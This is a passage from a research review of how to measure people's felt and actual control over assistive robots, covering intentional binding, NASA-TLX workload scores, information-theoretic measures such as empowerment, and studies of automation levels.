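The name "intentional binding" implies that the effect depends on the intention to act. Suzuki, Lush, Seth and Roseboom challenged this in a 2019 study, which NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019) summarises. Volunteers wore a virtual-reality headset and estimated the time between a button press and a tone. In one condition they pressed a virtual button themselves. In another they kept still and watched a virtual hand press it, while a device on the finger reproduced the touch of a real press. In a third condition the button went down by itself.

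Binding was about equally strong whether the volunteers pressed the button or watched the hand press it, and weaker when the button moved by itself. In a follow-up, people reported more agency when they had pressed the button themselves, a difference that binding had not shown. The researchers concluded that people perceive any events they take to be causally related as closer together in time, whether or not they intended them.

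Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, repeated the experiment three times with 26 people each and got a different result. These are the average estimates, in milliseconds:

| Experiment | Pressed the button | Watched a hand press it | Button moved alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 271 | 335 | 308 |
| 2 | 315 | 351 | 346 |
| 3 | 378 | 410 | 411 |

Shorter estimates mean more binding. In each experiment, people who pressed the button themselves gave the shortest estimates, and watching the hand produced no more binding than seeing the button move by itself. The third experiment followed the original most closely and even replayed recordings of each participant's own hand. Wiesing and Zimmermann conclude that intention matters after all. They first suspected that the original result arose because people's guesses drift towards the middle of the range, but their data did not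 support this. Their remaining suggestion, that the original hand-tracking device was imprecise, is tentative.

However, a real press differs from watching a virtual hand in both the intention to move and the feeling of the finger moving. Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2023) separated these two factors in *No Evidence in Favour of the Existence of 'Intentional' Binding*. Participants pressed a key themselves, had an experimenter push their finger down, or heard a tone in place of the press. A signal on the screen made this first event about equally predictable in all three conditions. Participants then estimated the time until a second event, a tone in one experiment and a visual signal in the other. Their estimates were no shorter for voluntary presses than for passive ones, but both were shorter than when a tone replaced the press.

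Wiesing and Zimmermann found more binding when people moved than when they only watched, and Kong and colleagues found that a moving finger was enough to produce binding, whoever moved it. Although their conclusions are harder to reconcile, the sensation of movement could explain both results. It would not explain why the original experiment found as much binding in people who kept still, but the failed replications make that finding doubtful.

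Causation probably affects binding as well. In *The developmental profile of temporal binding*, children and adults judged delays as shorter when an experimenter caused the effect than when the two events were unrelated, and shortest when they caused it themselves. Someone who watches a robot produce an effect might therefore show some binding without feeling any control over it.

Binding varies with control in some studies, such as Berberian et al., where it weakened as automation increased in a simulated aircraft task. But a shorter time estimate alone is poor evidence that a person felt in control. A study also needs, at a minimum, a baseline with the same bodily sensations, predictability and causal link, and few designs in robotics could provide one.

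### Do binding and questionnaires agree?

If binding and ratings measured the same experience, they should rise and fall together. Bergström, Knibbe and colleagues (2022), in *Sense of Agency and User Experience*, tested this with three ways to give a computer the same simple command: pressing a button, tapping a touchpad and tapping one's own forearm. With the clock method, binding was stronger for the forearm than for either device. In a second experiment, people played a simple game with the same three inputs and then rated how much control they had felt.

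The ratings only partly matched the binding scores. People felt more control with the forearm than with the touchpad, as binding predicted, but not more than with the button. They also performed better with the button. Bergström and colleagues suggest that other parts of the experience, such as success in the game, influence ratings of control. This is plausible and fits what Dong and colleagues found with the cursor. But the result could equally mean that binding reflects something about touching one's own skin that has little to do with control. Nobody has an independent measure of felt control to decide between these explanations.

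Bergström and colleagues also cite earlier studies that found no correlation between binding and ratings. The two ways of measuring binding may also give inconsistent results. Wiesing and Zimmermann cite a 2022 finding that scores from the clock and from interval estimates are uncorrelated. Kong and colleagues note that binding grows with longer delays when people estimate the interval but shrinks when they read the clock.

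The two-step account would predict some disagreement, since binding is meant to capture the automatic feeling of agency and ratings capture the judgement. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, examined this in a situation closer to using a robot. Participants gave a computer an instruction, the computer acted on it, and its action produced an outcome. In the first experiment, they pressed the spacebar as a general instruction or an arrow key as a specific one, and the computer then spoke a command in a synthetic voice.

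The participants showed binding for the computer's own action but not for the final outcome. In the second experiment, which used a game, they still judged that they had caused the outcome if it was meaningful and their instruction had been specific. This suggests that a person using a feeding robot might show binding for the start of the arm's movement but not for the bite, even if she says that she brought the food to her mouth. Measuring only binding or only explicit judgments would therefore give an incomplete answer.

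### Binding without a button press

Participants in nearly all these experiments pressed a button or tapped a surface. These actions are easier to time than the chewing, gaze or facial tension that a robot might respond to.

Endo and colleagues adapted the method to continuous movement. Twenty-two people pushed a handle towards a target while a cursor followed with a lag of 300, 500 or 700 milliseconds, and they estimated the lag after each reach. On some trials a motor pushed the handle towards the correct target or a wrong one. People underestimated the lag by an average of 78 milliseconds when the push was correct, 56 when there was none and 47 when it was wrong, but these averages did not differ reliably overall, and the pattern disappeared at the longest lag. Greater underestimation correlated moderately with higher ratings of agency (|r| = 0.41).

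Binding can therefore work without a button to some extent, but the reach still had a clear end, and participants made it to move the cursor. The method also required an artificial lag, which Endo and colleagues recognise as undesirable in a working machine. Each person completed 405 trials, and a diner who took 20 bites at a meal would need about 20 meals to provide as many.

Estimating intervals is a deeper problem with implicit signals, because people have to notice a signal to time it. To estimate the time between falling silent and the arm's first movement, a diner has to notice when she fell silent. She may then start using silence as a command, and the experiment would no longer measure what happens when she isn't thinking about the robot. The problem is worse when the signal is a brain response to an error, because she has no action to time. An experimenter could ask how long the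 robot took to correct itself after the mistake, but researchers use that kind of interval, between two external events, as a baseline because it involves no action by the person.

Sensory attenuation, the tendency for self-produced sensations to feel weaker, is not a good substitute. Wen and colleagues say it is unsuitable when the effect may come more than 200 milliseconds after the action, and a robot arm takes far longer to bring food. Brain recordings don't require people to answer questions or estimate times. Some brain responses that occur about 100 and 300 milliseconds after an event are smaller when people feel that they caused it. During continuous movement, a brain rhythm of 8 to 12 cycles per second weakens when people feel in control. But it also weakens when people concentrate or prepare to move, so a diner who had only started to pay attention to the arm could produce the same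 signal.

Collier and colleagues knew of no method for estimating the sense of agency in real time. They propose the angle between the direction the user pushes the joystick and the direction the robot moves as a possible stand-in for one part of it. If the user pushes right and the arm moves left, the angle is 180 degrees. In implicit control the user gives no direction, so there is no angle to calculate. Questionnaires, despite their faults, are therefore the practical way for now to study felt control over robots that use implicit control.

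### Measuring workload

The usual questionnaire for workload is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland introduced in 1988. After a task, the user rates six things on scales from 0 to 100:

- mental demand: how much thinking, deciding or searching the task took
- physical demand: how much bodily activity it took
- temporal demand: how hurried the pace felt
- performance: how successful the user was, from perfect (0) to failure (100)
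- effort: how hard the user had to work to reach that level of performance
- frustration: how irritated, stressed or discouraged the user felt

In the weighted version, the user also sees the six headings in pairs and picks the one that contributed more to the workload. Six headings make 15 pairs, so the number of times she picks each one gives weights from 0 to 5 that add up to 15. Suppose a diner gives these answers after a meal with a feeding robot:

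| Subscale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 60 | 5 | 300 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 40 | 3 | 120 |
| Performance | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Effort | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Frustration | 50 | 4 | 200 |
| Total | 210 | 15 | 690 |

Her weighted score is 690 / 15 = 46. Her raw score is the plain average, 210 / 6 = 35. Many researchers prefer the raw score because it needs no paired comparisons. The two scores for the same meal differ by 11 points, so a reader who compares studies has to check which version each one used.

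There are more serious objections to adding up the six ratings at all. Mental and physical demand are burdens that a task places on someone, while frustration and poor performance are often results of it. If a second diner rated mental demand at 10 and physical demand at 60, with her other ratings the same, her raw score would also be 35. The first diner needs a robot that is easier to understand and the second needs one that brings the food closer, but researchers couldn't tell this from the totals. They can avoid this problem by reporting the six ratings separately.

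The performance rating is hard to interpret when a machine does most of the task. A diner who got all her food without spilling any might rate her own success as perfect, or credit the robot instead. The frustration rating can overlap with the measure of control, because a robot that fails to respond to its user will both frustrate her and make her feel less in control. A study might then find that felt control falls as workload rises, partly because both questionnaires recorded the same annoyance.

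A secondary task gives an estimate of workload that doesn't depend on the user's opinion. The researcher might ask her to press a pedal whenever a light comes on, first on its own and then while a robot arm feeds her. If her reaction time rises from 400 to 550 milliseconds, using the robot apparently takes up some of her attention. However, she may also have slowed down because she decided that the light matters less than the food. Many people who need an assistive robot cannot press a pedal, and the obvious alternatives can interfere with the robot. For example, saying "yes" to each light would stop an arm that waits for speech to end.

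Physiological measures include pupil size, heart rate and brain activity. They can follow changes from second to second without asking the user anything, but they also respond to many things other than control and workload. Pupils widen with mental effort but also when the room gets darker, and the heart beats faster from fear as well as from exertion. Wen and colleagues mention muscle activity as a source of noise in scalp recordings, which is a particular problem when the person is chewing.

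### Does effort change felt control?

Effort could strengthen or weaken the feeling of control. When a person works hard at something, she has many sensations of contributing to it, which might make her feel more strongly that she is doing it. But effort can also be a sign that things aren't going as she intended, and a second task leaves her less attention for noticing the effects of the first.

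In the experiment by Endo and colleagues, the motor supplied part of the force that moved the handle. Participants supplied about 77% of the force when the motor pushed towards the correct target and 80% when it pushed towards a wrong one. Yet they rated their agency higher when the push was correct (0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1) than when it was wrong (0.56). Endo and colleagues conclude that the sense of control is at least partly independent of how much physical effort a person contributes.

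The evidence for this is modest. The difference between the ratings of 0.68 and 0.56 was not statistically significant at the usual threshold, and the force differed by only three percentage points. Ratings were highest, at 0.76, when the motor did nothing and the participants supplied all the force. The correct and wrong pushes also differed in both effort and result. The correct push moved the handle where the person wanted it to go, which on the goal-based view would by itself raise felt control. To isolate effort, an experimenter would have to make the handle heavier or lighter while keeping the result of each reach the same.

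Mental load is difficult to study with intentional binding because judging a short interval takes attention. If a person holds a list of numbers in mind while estimating the delay before a tone, her estimate may change because her attention is divided, not because she feels more or less in control. She would need to hold the same list in mind during the baseline trials.

The choice of questionnaire can also create a link between effort and agency. Zopf and colleagues used the Sense of Agency Rating Scale, which Polito and others had developed to study hypnosis. One of its two parts measures involuntariness, a reduced sense of control over one's own actions. The other measures effortlessness, with statements such as "My experiences and actions occurred effortlessly". A hard task lowers the effortlessness score almost by definition, so a researcher who interpreted a low score as a loss of control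 would find that effort reduces agency, regardless of how much control participants felt.

### The work of watching a machine

A diner who is fed by a robot arm without pressing any buttons will probably report little physical effort, but she may still be watching the arm closely in case it comes while she is swallowing. If she thinks of the task as eating, she may not count this watching when she rates mental demand. She is more likely to report it if the researcher asks about it directly, for example by asking how much of the meal she spent checking what the robot was about to do.

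Holding back can also add to workload. Some participants in the bite-timing study felt that they had to keep still, and the effort this took left almost no trace in the robot's sensors. A count of commands or movements would have recorded it as rest.

A single score at the end also averages over the whole meal. If 19 bites go smoothly and the arm comes too close on the twentieth, a diner might rate the meal as easy, although she made an intense effort for a few seconds when she needed to intervene. A secondary task or a physiological recording each time the arm approaches could detect this effort better than a questionnaire after the meal.

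Low workload scores are hardest to interpret when the user has stopped watching. Wen and colleagues describe reports of drivers who fell asleep while their cars steered themselves, and an experiment in which drivers failed to prevent a crash even though the system had got them to hold the wheel and look at the road. Such a driver could truthfully report very little workload. A low score from a robot's user can likewise mean either that the robot needs no supervision or that the user isn't supervising it. To tell which, a researcher would have to make the robot do something wrong and see whether the user stops it in time.

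## How can a user's actual control be measured?

An experimenter can measure a user's actual control by changing what the user does and recording what the robot does in response. Influence, steering, veto and rule-setting each need a separate measure.

### The arbitration weight and the disagreement angle

The arbitration weight α is the robot's share of the combined command, but it doesn't fully measure the user's control. In the system that Collier and colleagues built, α applied only to the direction of movement. Even at α = 1, when the robot chose the direction, the arm moved only while the user was working the joystick, and the joystick set the speed except very close to the target. A feeding robot on a timer also has α = 1, but its user doesn't control whether the arm moves or how fast.

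The effect of α also depends on how far the two commands differ. If the user and the robot both aim straight ahead, the arm goes straight ahead whatever α is. The angle between the user's command and the executed one, which Collier and colleagues propose as a stand-in for part of the sense of agency, takes this into account. They call it the disagreement angle:

θ = atan2(|executed × user|, executed · user)

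Suppose the user's command is to go forward and the robot's is to go right, with equal force. The executed command then has a forward part of 1 − α and a rightward part of α, so tan θ = α / (1 − α). The angle grows much more slowly if the robot's command is only 30° away from the user's:

| α | Angle if the commands are perpendicular | Angle if they differ by 30° |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 18° | 7° |
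| 0.5 | 45° | 15° |
| 0.75 | 72° | 23° |
| 1 | 90° | 30° |

In the study, 24 people rated their sense of agency after guiding the arm at five values of α. The average angle tended to be larger in trials where the rating fell below 3, the midpoint of the five-point scale. Collier and colleagues plotted this relationship but gave no correlation. Raising α increased the angle and lowered the ratings, so the angle may not help predict the ratings once α is known. Comparing trials with the same α but different angles would show whether it does.

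However the angle relates to ratings, it describes the arm's movement and comes close to measuring steering from moment to moment. It can still mislead, because a user who gives up and pushes the joystick wherever the arm is already going will produce an angle near zero without steering the arm.

### Measuring influence in bits

Mutual information can measure influence without any command. It is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a user's behaviour B and a robot's action R,

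I(B; R) = H(R) − H(R | B)

where H is entropy, or uncertainty, in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Suppose that a diner is chewing half the time, and that the arm should stop when she chews and go when she doesn't. If it makes both kinds of mistake equally often and is right with probability p, the mutual information is

I = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

At 70% accuracy this gives 0.12 bits, and at 95% it gives 0.71. A fixed timer scores zero, because knowing whether she is chewing doesn't help predict what the arm will do. A robot that is right only 5% of the time also scores 0.71, because it nearly always does the opposite of what it should, so its action is just as predictable from her behaviour.

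Mutual information can also be positive when the user has no influence. A diner who learns the timer's rhythm may finish chewing just before each bite, and her chewing will then predict the arm's movement although the arm ignores it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses directed information, which counts only what a person's actions add to a prediction based on past events. The timed arm's past movements already predict its next one, so her chewing adds nothing. An experimenter could also give the robot's software a recording of her chewing from another part of the meal and see whether the arm behaves differently.

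Measured control depends heavily on which of the user's behaviours the researcher chooses. The bite-timing software WAFFLE bases its decisions on sensor data about the diner's movements, so anyone with the full data could predict almost all of the arm's stops and starts. The volunteers' button presses, which reflect their choices, would predict them much less well.

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) measures the human's share of an outcome as the uncertainty that remains once the automation's part is known:

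human share = H(outcome | automation) / H(outcome)

Suppose a robot proposes "stop" and "go" equally often, and the user reverses one in ten proposals of each kind. Her share is 0.47. If she accepts every proposal, her share is zero, even if she checked each one and could have reversed it. The ratio measures the influence she used, which may be much less than the influence she had.

### Empowerment

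Empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, measures the influence available to someone. It is the largest mutual information between actions and later states that any pattern of behaviour could produce:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Here p(a) is how often the person takes each action. If a diner chews 90% of the time and the arm is 95% accurate, the mutual information is 0.30 bits. With an even mix of chewing and not chewing, it would be 0.71 bits, which is her empowerment over this choice.

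The original definition of empowerment counts only the later states that the agent, here the person, can sense. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the idea, describes it as a combined measure of influence on the world and perception of it. By that definition, a diner who could not perceive the arm's response would have no empowerment, even if her chewing stopped the arm every time. To measure influence separately from awareness, researchers should use the robot's movements as the outcome.

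Some designers now build assistants to increase the user's empowerment, so that the assistant doesn't have to guess her goal. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) illustrates the appeal with two agents locked in separate rooms. The one with a key has more empowerment, whether or not it leaves. The paper warns that an assistant that empowers one person may disempower another. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models that help people write code. The assistant writes the predictable parts of the code and leaves the important design decisions to the person.

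However, more empowerment doesn't always help people get what they want. In an example by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a user has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One robot lets her flip seven switches that have nothing to do with her goals, while another responds to the actions that achieve them. Her empowerment is 9 bits with the switches and 3.7 bits with the useful robot, so an assistant built to maximise empowerment would give her the switches.

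The example is contrived, but the problem can also arise without useless switches. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 possible situations each, in which every outcome was something the user might want. In 57.8% of the environments, the situation with the most empowerment was also the one where outcomes revealed the most about the user's goal. That is far more often than chance, but the two measures still favoured different situations in many environments. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes measuring a person's power by the range of goals she could attain, which also avoids guessing her current goal.

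### Why influence is not steering

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give another example, in which a user has two equally likely goals. She reaches the one she is pursuing 90% of the time and neither goal the other 10%, so the outcomes carry 0.9 bits of information about her goal. If someone secretly swaps the two goal outcomes, the outcomes still carry 0.9 bits, but she never gets what she wants.

This assumes that she goes on acting as before. With two buttons, she would probably notice the swap and press the other one. She could not adapt if the signal were involuntary. Suppose a diner has spasms during half of the arm's approaches, and each spasm stops the arm. Her influence is one bit, the maximum when the arm can only stop or go. But she cannot produce a spasm to stop the arm or suppress one to let it approach.

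Brain responses to errors have the same limitation. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) describes these responses as usefully automatic and involuntary, because a robot can collect them without interrupting the task. According to *Affective Aspects of Perceived Loss of Control*, systems that monitor the brain this way do not require the user to be aware of what information passes to the machine. Such a system could bring the user the right object more often while giving her no way to send a correction on purpose.

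### Asking users to steer

The most direct way to measure a user's control is to ask the user to steer the robot. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals that are "not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. An experimenter can set the goal by asking a diner, at random moments, to make the robot delay, hurry or stop, and then record whether the robot does so within a few seconds and how long it takes.

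The words "not a foregone conclusion" matter because the arm often pauses without anyone trying to make it pause. The test therefore needs approaches with no instruction as a baseline. Suppose the arm pauses in 8 of 20 approaches without an instruction and in 14 of 20 when the diner is trying to delay it. Success rises from 40% to 70%, which is half of the possible improvement:

(0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.5

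With so few trials, the true rise could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to about 60 percentage points. A 20-bite meal would be too short to test even one instruction properly. Averaging response times over only the successes would make the robot look faster than it is, so researchers should count each failure as taking longer than the time limit.

The diner's score will depend on what she knows about the robot. *Delineating implicit and explicit processes in neurofeedback learning*, which concerns people learning to change their own brain activity, distinguishes knowing that one's behaviour influences the feedback from having an idea of how to influence it. Researchers could run the steering test before telling the diner that the robot responds to her, again after telling her, and a third time after explaining which behaviour it responds to. A large improvement on the third test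 would mean that the robot is steerable but that people are unlikely to discover how.

In *sEEG-based brain-computer interfacing in a large adult and pediatric cohort*, people tried to move a cursor towards a target using brain signals. The software adapted to each person during a first run of 5 to 10 trials. The researchers excluded that run and then fixed the settings, so that they would not mistake the software's adaptation for the person's learning. A test of CRAFTT, the feeding robot that adjusts its speed and distance in response to the user's facial expressions, would need a similar precaution.

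Error responses complicate the test. If the experimenter asks a user to send the arm to the bowl, she will see any movement towards the cup as an error, and her involuntary response may turn the arm round. She would then pass without having sent a command. A stricter test would ask her to turn the arm away from an object she believes is the right one.

Giving users instructions also solves a problem with monitoring robots in everyday use, where logs rarely record what the user was trying to do. In an instructed test, the experimenter knows the goal and can measure how often users achieve it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show how to use only that rate and the rate expected by chance to calculate a minimum for the information that outcomes carry about people's goals. With three equally likely instructions and 80% success, the minimum is 0.66 bits out of a possible 1.58. It would be 0.58 bits if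 the robot never did what the user was asked to make it do, so the figure means little without the success rate.

### Testing the veto and the rules

An experimenter can measure a user's veto by telling them to stop the arm when it is at various distances from the mouth, and recording how often it stops before contact. With the version of WAFFLE used in the home trials, chewing or talking would never stop the arm in the last 5 centimetres, where it no longer responded to them. The user's reaction time also limits the veto, even when the robot would obey.

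The experimenter should also check whether the arm stays stopped. WAFFLE's arm moves again once the diner stops chewing, talking and moving her head, so she can keep it still only by continuing to do one of these. If the arm instead moved only while she pressed a button, she could stop it by letting go, and it would stay stopped until she pressed again.

For rule-setting, researchers can list what the user may change and then check that each change has an effect. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, argue that people's choices must shape the outcome, and that a system undermines control if its algorithms overrule their adjustments. Researchers could easily check WAFFLE's assertiveness setting by running the software on the same recorded meal at each of the five settings and comparing when the arm would have moved. They should also list rules that users want but cannot set, such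 as having the arm wait while a companion is talking.

Ratings of agency cannot replace these checks. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, people adjusted a powered hip device to their own liking, yet they felt less in control with the assistance they had chosen (agency score 0.49) than when the device gave none (0.8). This comparison does not isolate the effect of choosing, because the device pushed on their legs only when it was assisting.

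### Comparing judged control with true control

Psychologists have tasks in which they vary a person's true control and ask how much control she thinks she had. In one that Metcalfe and Greene introduced in 2007, students used a mouse to move a box that had to touch falling Xs and avoid Os. On some trials the computer added random noise to the box's position ("turbulence"), and on others it gave credit for near misses ("magic"). Metcalfe, Eich and Castel (2010), in *Metacognition of agency across the lifespan*, repeated the task with 43 students and added a delay between the mouse and the box. The students rated their performance and their control from 0 to 100:

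| Condition | Xs touched | Judged performance | Judged control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 81% | 73 | 80 |
| Magic | 93% | 86 | 84 |
| Delay of 250 ms | 43% | 39 | 35 |
| Turbulence of the same size | 33% | 24 | 18 |

Metcalfe and colleagues conclude that the students recognised their loss of control in every altered condition, including magic, but the result for magic depends on how they calculated it. The students' ratings of control rose slightly in that condition, from 80 to 84, which on its own would suggest that unearned success made them feel slightly more in control. Their ratings of performance rose more, however, and after subtracting the change in judged performance, Metcalfe and colleagues found a deficit in judged control of about 8 points.

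Asking people whether they had control, yes or no, makes it easier to separate how accurately they detect control from how readily they claim it. Yon, Bunce and Press (2020), in *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur*, had 48 people make circular hand movements while watching a dot. On half the trials the dot followed the hand, and on the rest it replayed a path from an earlier trial. People said they controlled the dot on 88% of the trials where they did and 36% of those where they did not. Someone who always claimed control would have said yes on 100% of both kinds of trial.

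Researchers could adapt this design to a feeding robot. The arm would respond to the diner on half of its approaches and replay pauses from an earlier meal on the rest. A separate safety stop would be available throughout. After each bite, the diner would say whether the arm had responded to her. Her answers would show whether she could tell when she was influencing the arm, and the steering test would show what she could do with that influence.

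Other tasks grade true control more finely. *Investigating the sense of agency and its relation to subclinical traits* interrupts a person's control of a cursor with freezes and jitters of 600 milliseconds, and calculates true control as the percentage of time without them. Five interruptions in a 10-second trial would leave 70% control. *New measures of agency from an adaptive sensorimotor task* adjusts the difficulty during the task, and needs fewer than 100 trials to estimate the least control a person can detect.

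Skill at judging control over a cursor may not carry over to judging control over a robot. In *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency*, people judged which of two actions they had controlled more and rated their confidence. The researchers altered either what people saw of their movement or the movement's outcome. People's confidence tracked their accuracy about equally well in both cases, but those who did well with movements did not reliably do well with outcomes.

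No published study appears to have measured both felt and actual control in a robot that acts on implicit signals. The closest studies use deliberate input. *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions* (Evans, Gale and colleagues, 2015) verified that people had reasonable control over a brain-machine interface and studied their sense of agency over it. *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency* (Caspar, De Beir and colleagues, 2021) did similar work with a robotic hand that participants moved by imagining movements, which makes the brain signal an explicit command.

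*Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) combines a game controller with gaze tracking. Its evaluation includes how much input operators give and how much they agree with the statement "I felt I was in control of the robot." But the amount of input does not measure actual control, because an operator may give little input when the arm is doing what she wants or when she has stopped trying to correct it.

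One person who had used CRAFTT told Gupta and colleagues, "I really felt I could stop it with my reactions." The steering test could check this claim, but Gupta and colleagues report no trial in which they asked anyone to stop it with their reactions.

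## Does more robot autonomy make people feel less in control?

More robot autonomy often makes people feel less in control, but not always. In an aircraft task and with a robot arm, people felt less in control as the machine took over more of the work. In some steering tasks, they felt at least as much control as before, even though a computer was overruling many of their movements. Some people prefer more automation even when it makes them feel less in control.

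### Tasks in which felt control fell

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, asked 13 people from a French aerospace laboratory, none of them expert pilots, to supervise a simulated aircraft. When another aircraft appeared on the flight path, the task was to choose a new heading, dial it in with a scroll wheel and press a button to engage it. The researchers automated these steps one by one:

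| Level | Chooses the heading | Dials it in | Engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person | Person | Person |
| 2 | Computer | Person | Person |
| 3 | Computer | Computer | Person |
| 4 | Computer | Computer | Computer |

A message appeared 0.75 to 2.25 seconds after the command took effect, showing whether the command had resolved the conflict. Participants estimated this delay. After nine trials at each level, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. With each increase in automation, their delay estimates grew longer, which means weaker intentional binding, and their ratings fell.

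The step from level 3 to level 4 is hard to interpret because participants at level 4 pressed nothing and timed the delay from a light and a sound. Kong and colleagues found that the feeling of a moving finger may by itself shorten such estimates. But levels 1 to 3 all ended with the same button press, and the estimates still lengthened from one level to the next, so the missing press can't be the whole explanation.

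Berberian and colleagues also report that each person's time estimates and ratings were closely related across the four levels (average r = −0.84). This is weak evidence that the two measure the same experience, because each correlation uses only four points, and any two quantities that change steadily over four levels will correlate strongly.

The low ratings at level 4 could be accurate, since people who only watched had not caused the manoeuvre. But at level 3, participants could still withhold approval, because the aircraft would not turn until they pressed the button. They still felt that they had caused less than at level 2.

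Coyle and others found a similar decline when a computer helped people move a mouse pointer onto a target, according to the review *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*. A tone followed their click. Binding persisted with mild help but weakened significantly with medium and high help.

Collier and colleagues had 24 participants use a joystick to steer a real robot arm towards a small can, once at each of five arbitration weights (α) from 0 to 1. Afterwards, participants rated four statements, such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm." Ratings on all four fell as α rose. Differences were clearest in the middle of the range, with less evidence of a difference among the very low or very high values.

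The robot had the correct goal object and always aimed straight at it, so wrong guesses did not cause the drop in ratings. Participants felt somewhat less in control even though the robot was helping them do what they intended.

Participants were also thinking about the robot's help when they rated their agency. The researchers had explained α with a diagram and let them practise with a dial that changed it. In the test, participants did the task in pairs of trials, said which trial had given more assistance, and rated their agency for the second. Someone who has just decided that the robot was helping a lot may give a lower rating for that reason alone. However, participants compared the assistance correctly in three rounds out of five on average, and when the two values of α differed by only 0.1, most judged the trials to be equal.

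Participants felt more agency in trials where the arm took a longer path (r = 0.52 over 120 trials). Collier and colleagues interpret this as a possible trade-off between agency and performance. Each person contributed five of the 120 trials, so the trials are not independent, and the very small p-value (about 10⁻⁹) overstates the certainty. The correlation arises because lowering α both lengthens the path and raises the agency ratings. Testing whether efficiency itself reduces people's sense of agency would require comparing long and short paths at the same α. The trade-off is not strict, since in some trials at high α the arm took a nearly direct path and participants still rated their agency above the midpoint of the scale.

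### Tasks in which it held steady or rose

Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, had people use a joystick to keep a cursor at the centre of a bar that moved unpredictably across a screen. The computer reduced their error by a fixed percentage. If the joystick would have put the cursor 60 pixels from the centre, the cursor appeared 40 pixels away at 33% automation, 6 pixels away at 90% and exactly on the centre at 100%. After each trial, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they had felt that the cursor was under their control. Thirty people took part in each of two experiments:

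| Automation | Rating of control, compared with no automation |
|---|---|
| 33% | Higher |
| 66% | No reliable difference |
| 80%, 85% and 90% | No reliable difference |
| 95% and 100% | Lower |

In Ueda and colleagues' study, only 33% automation reliably made people feel more in control than they did without help. From there to 90%, they felt about as much control as without help, even though at 90% the joystick had only a tenth of its normal effect on the cursor. These comparisons support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that automation enhanced the sense of agency until it exceeded 90%. Participants' ratings of their own performance kept rising up to 100% automation, where the joystick had no effect.

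The experiment also hid signs of automation that would be hard to hide in a household robot. Nobody told the participants about the automation, and the cursor stayed invisible for the first five seconds of each trial, so they could not see it start moving before they did. It vanished again if they stopped moving it for more than a second.

In an earlier experiment, Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, asked 17 students to steer a moving dot into a square with the left and right arrow keys. The dot responded after 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. In half the trials, once the dot was heading roughly towards the square, the computer ignored any key press that would have turned it away. It ignored about 42% of all presses, and only one student noticed the pattern.

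At the two longer delays, the help got the dot to the square sooner and the students felt more in control. At 100 milliseconds, it made no reliable difference to either. In a statistical model of the data, the help was related to felt control only through better performance. But felt control depended on more than performance, because students felt less in control with help at a 400-millisecond delay than without help at 100 milliseconds, even though they performed at least as well.

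Driving is closer to using an assistive robot. In *Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance* (Wen, Yun and colleagues, 2021), 19 men drove a simulated car at about 60 km/h until another vehicle cut in 30 metres ahead and slowed abruptly. In half the trials, the car began braking by itself after 100 milliseconds, about 600 milliseconds before a driver would normally reach the pedal. The drivers did not know about the system. They rated their driving as better with it, but rated their control almost the same with and without it, above 5 out of 7 in both cases.

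The study had only 19 drivers, so it could have missed a small loss of felt control. The system also acted for no more than four seconds and did what the drivers were already about to do. But in another simulator study, described in Wen and colleagues' 2019 review of driving automation, drivers felt less agency with steering assistance than without it, even though it intervened only when the car was leaving the road.

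### Does it matter who programs the robot?

In their survey about four versions of a household robot, Yang and colleagues looked at autonomy together with another factor, the involvement of a third party. They fitted a model to the ratings of their 21 participants, who were all aged between 18 and 34:

predicted agency = 3.37 − 0.87A − 2.00T + 0.98AT

A is 1 if the robot acts on its own and 0 if somebody drives it. T is 1 if a third party programs or drives it and 0 if the user does. On a scale from 1 to 5, the model gives these predictions:

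| Robot | A | T | Predicted agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user drives it | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |
| The user teaches it by demonstration | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Fully autonomous, programmed by the manufacturer | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| A professional drives it remotely | 0 | 1 | 1.4 |

Autonomy lowers people's sense of control by 0.9 points when the user programs or drives the robot, but raises it by 0.1 when a third party does. People apparently felt no more in control of a robot driven by a third party than of one that ran itself. Third-party involvement lowers the sense of control by 2.0 points when somebody drives the robot and by 1.0 when it acts on its own. For users who said they trusted the third party, the predicted score for the remotely driven robot rises to 2.6.

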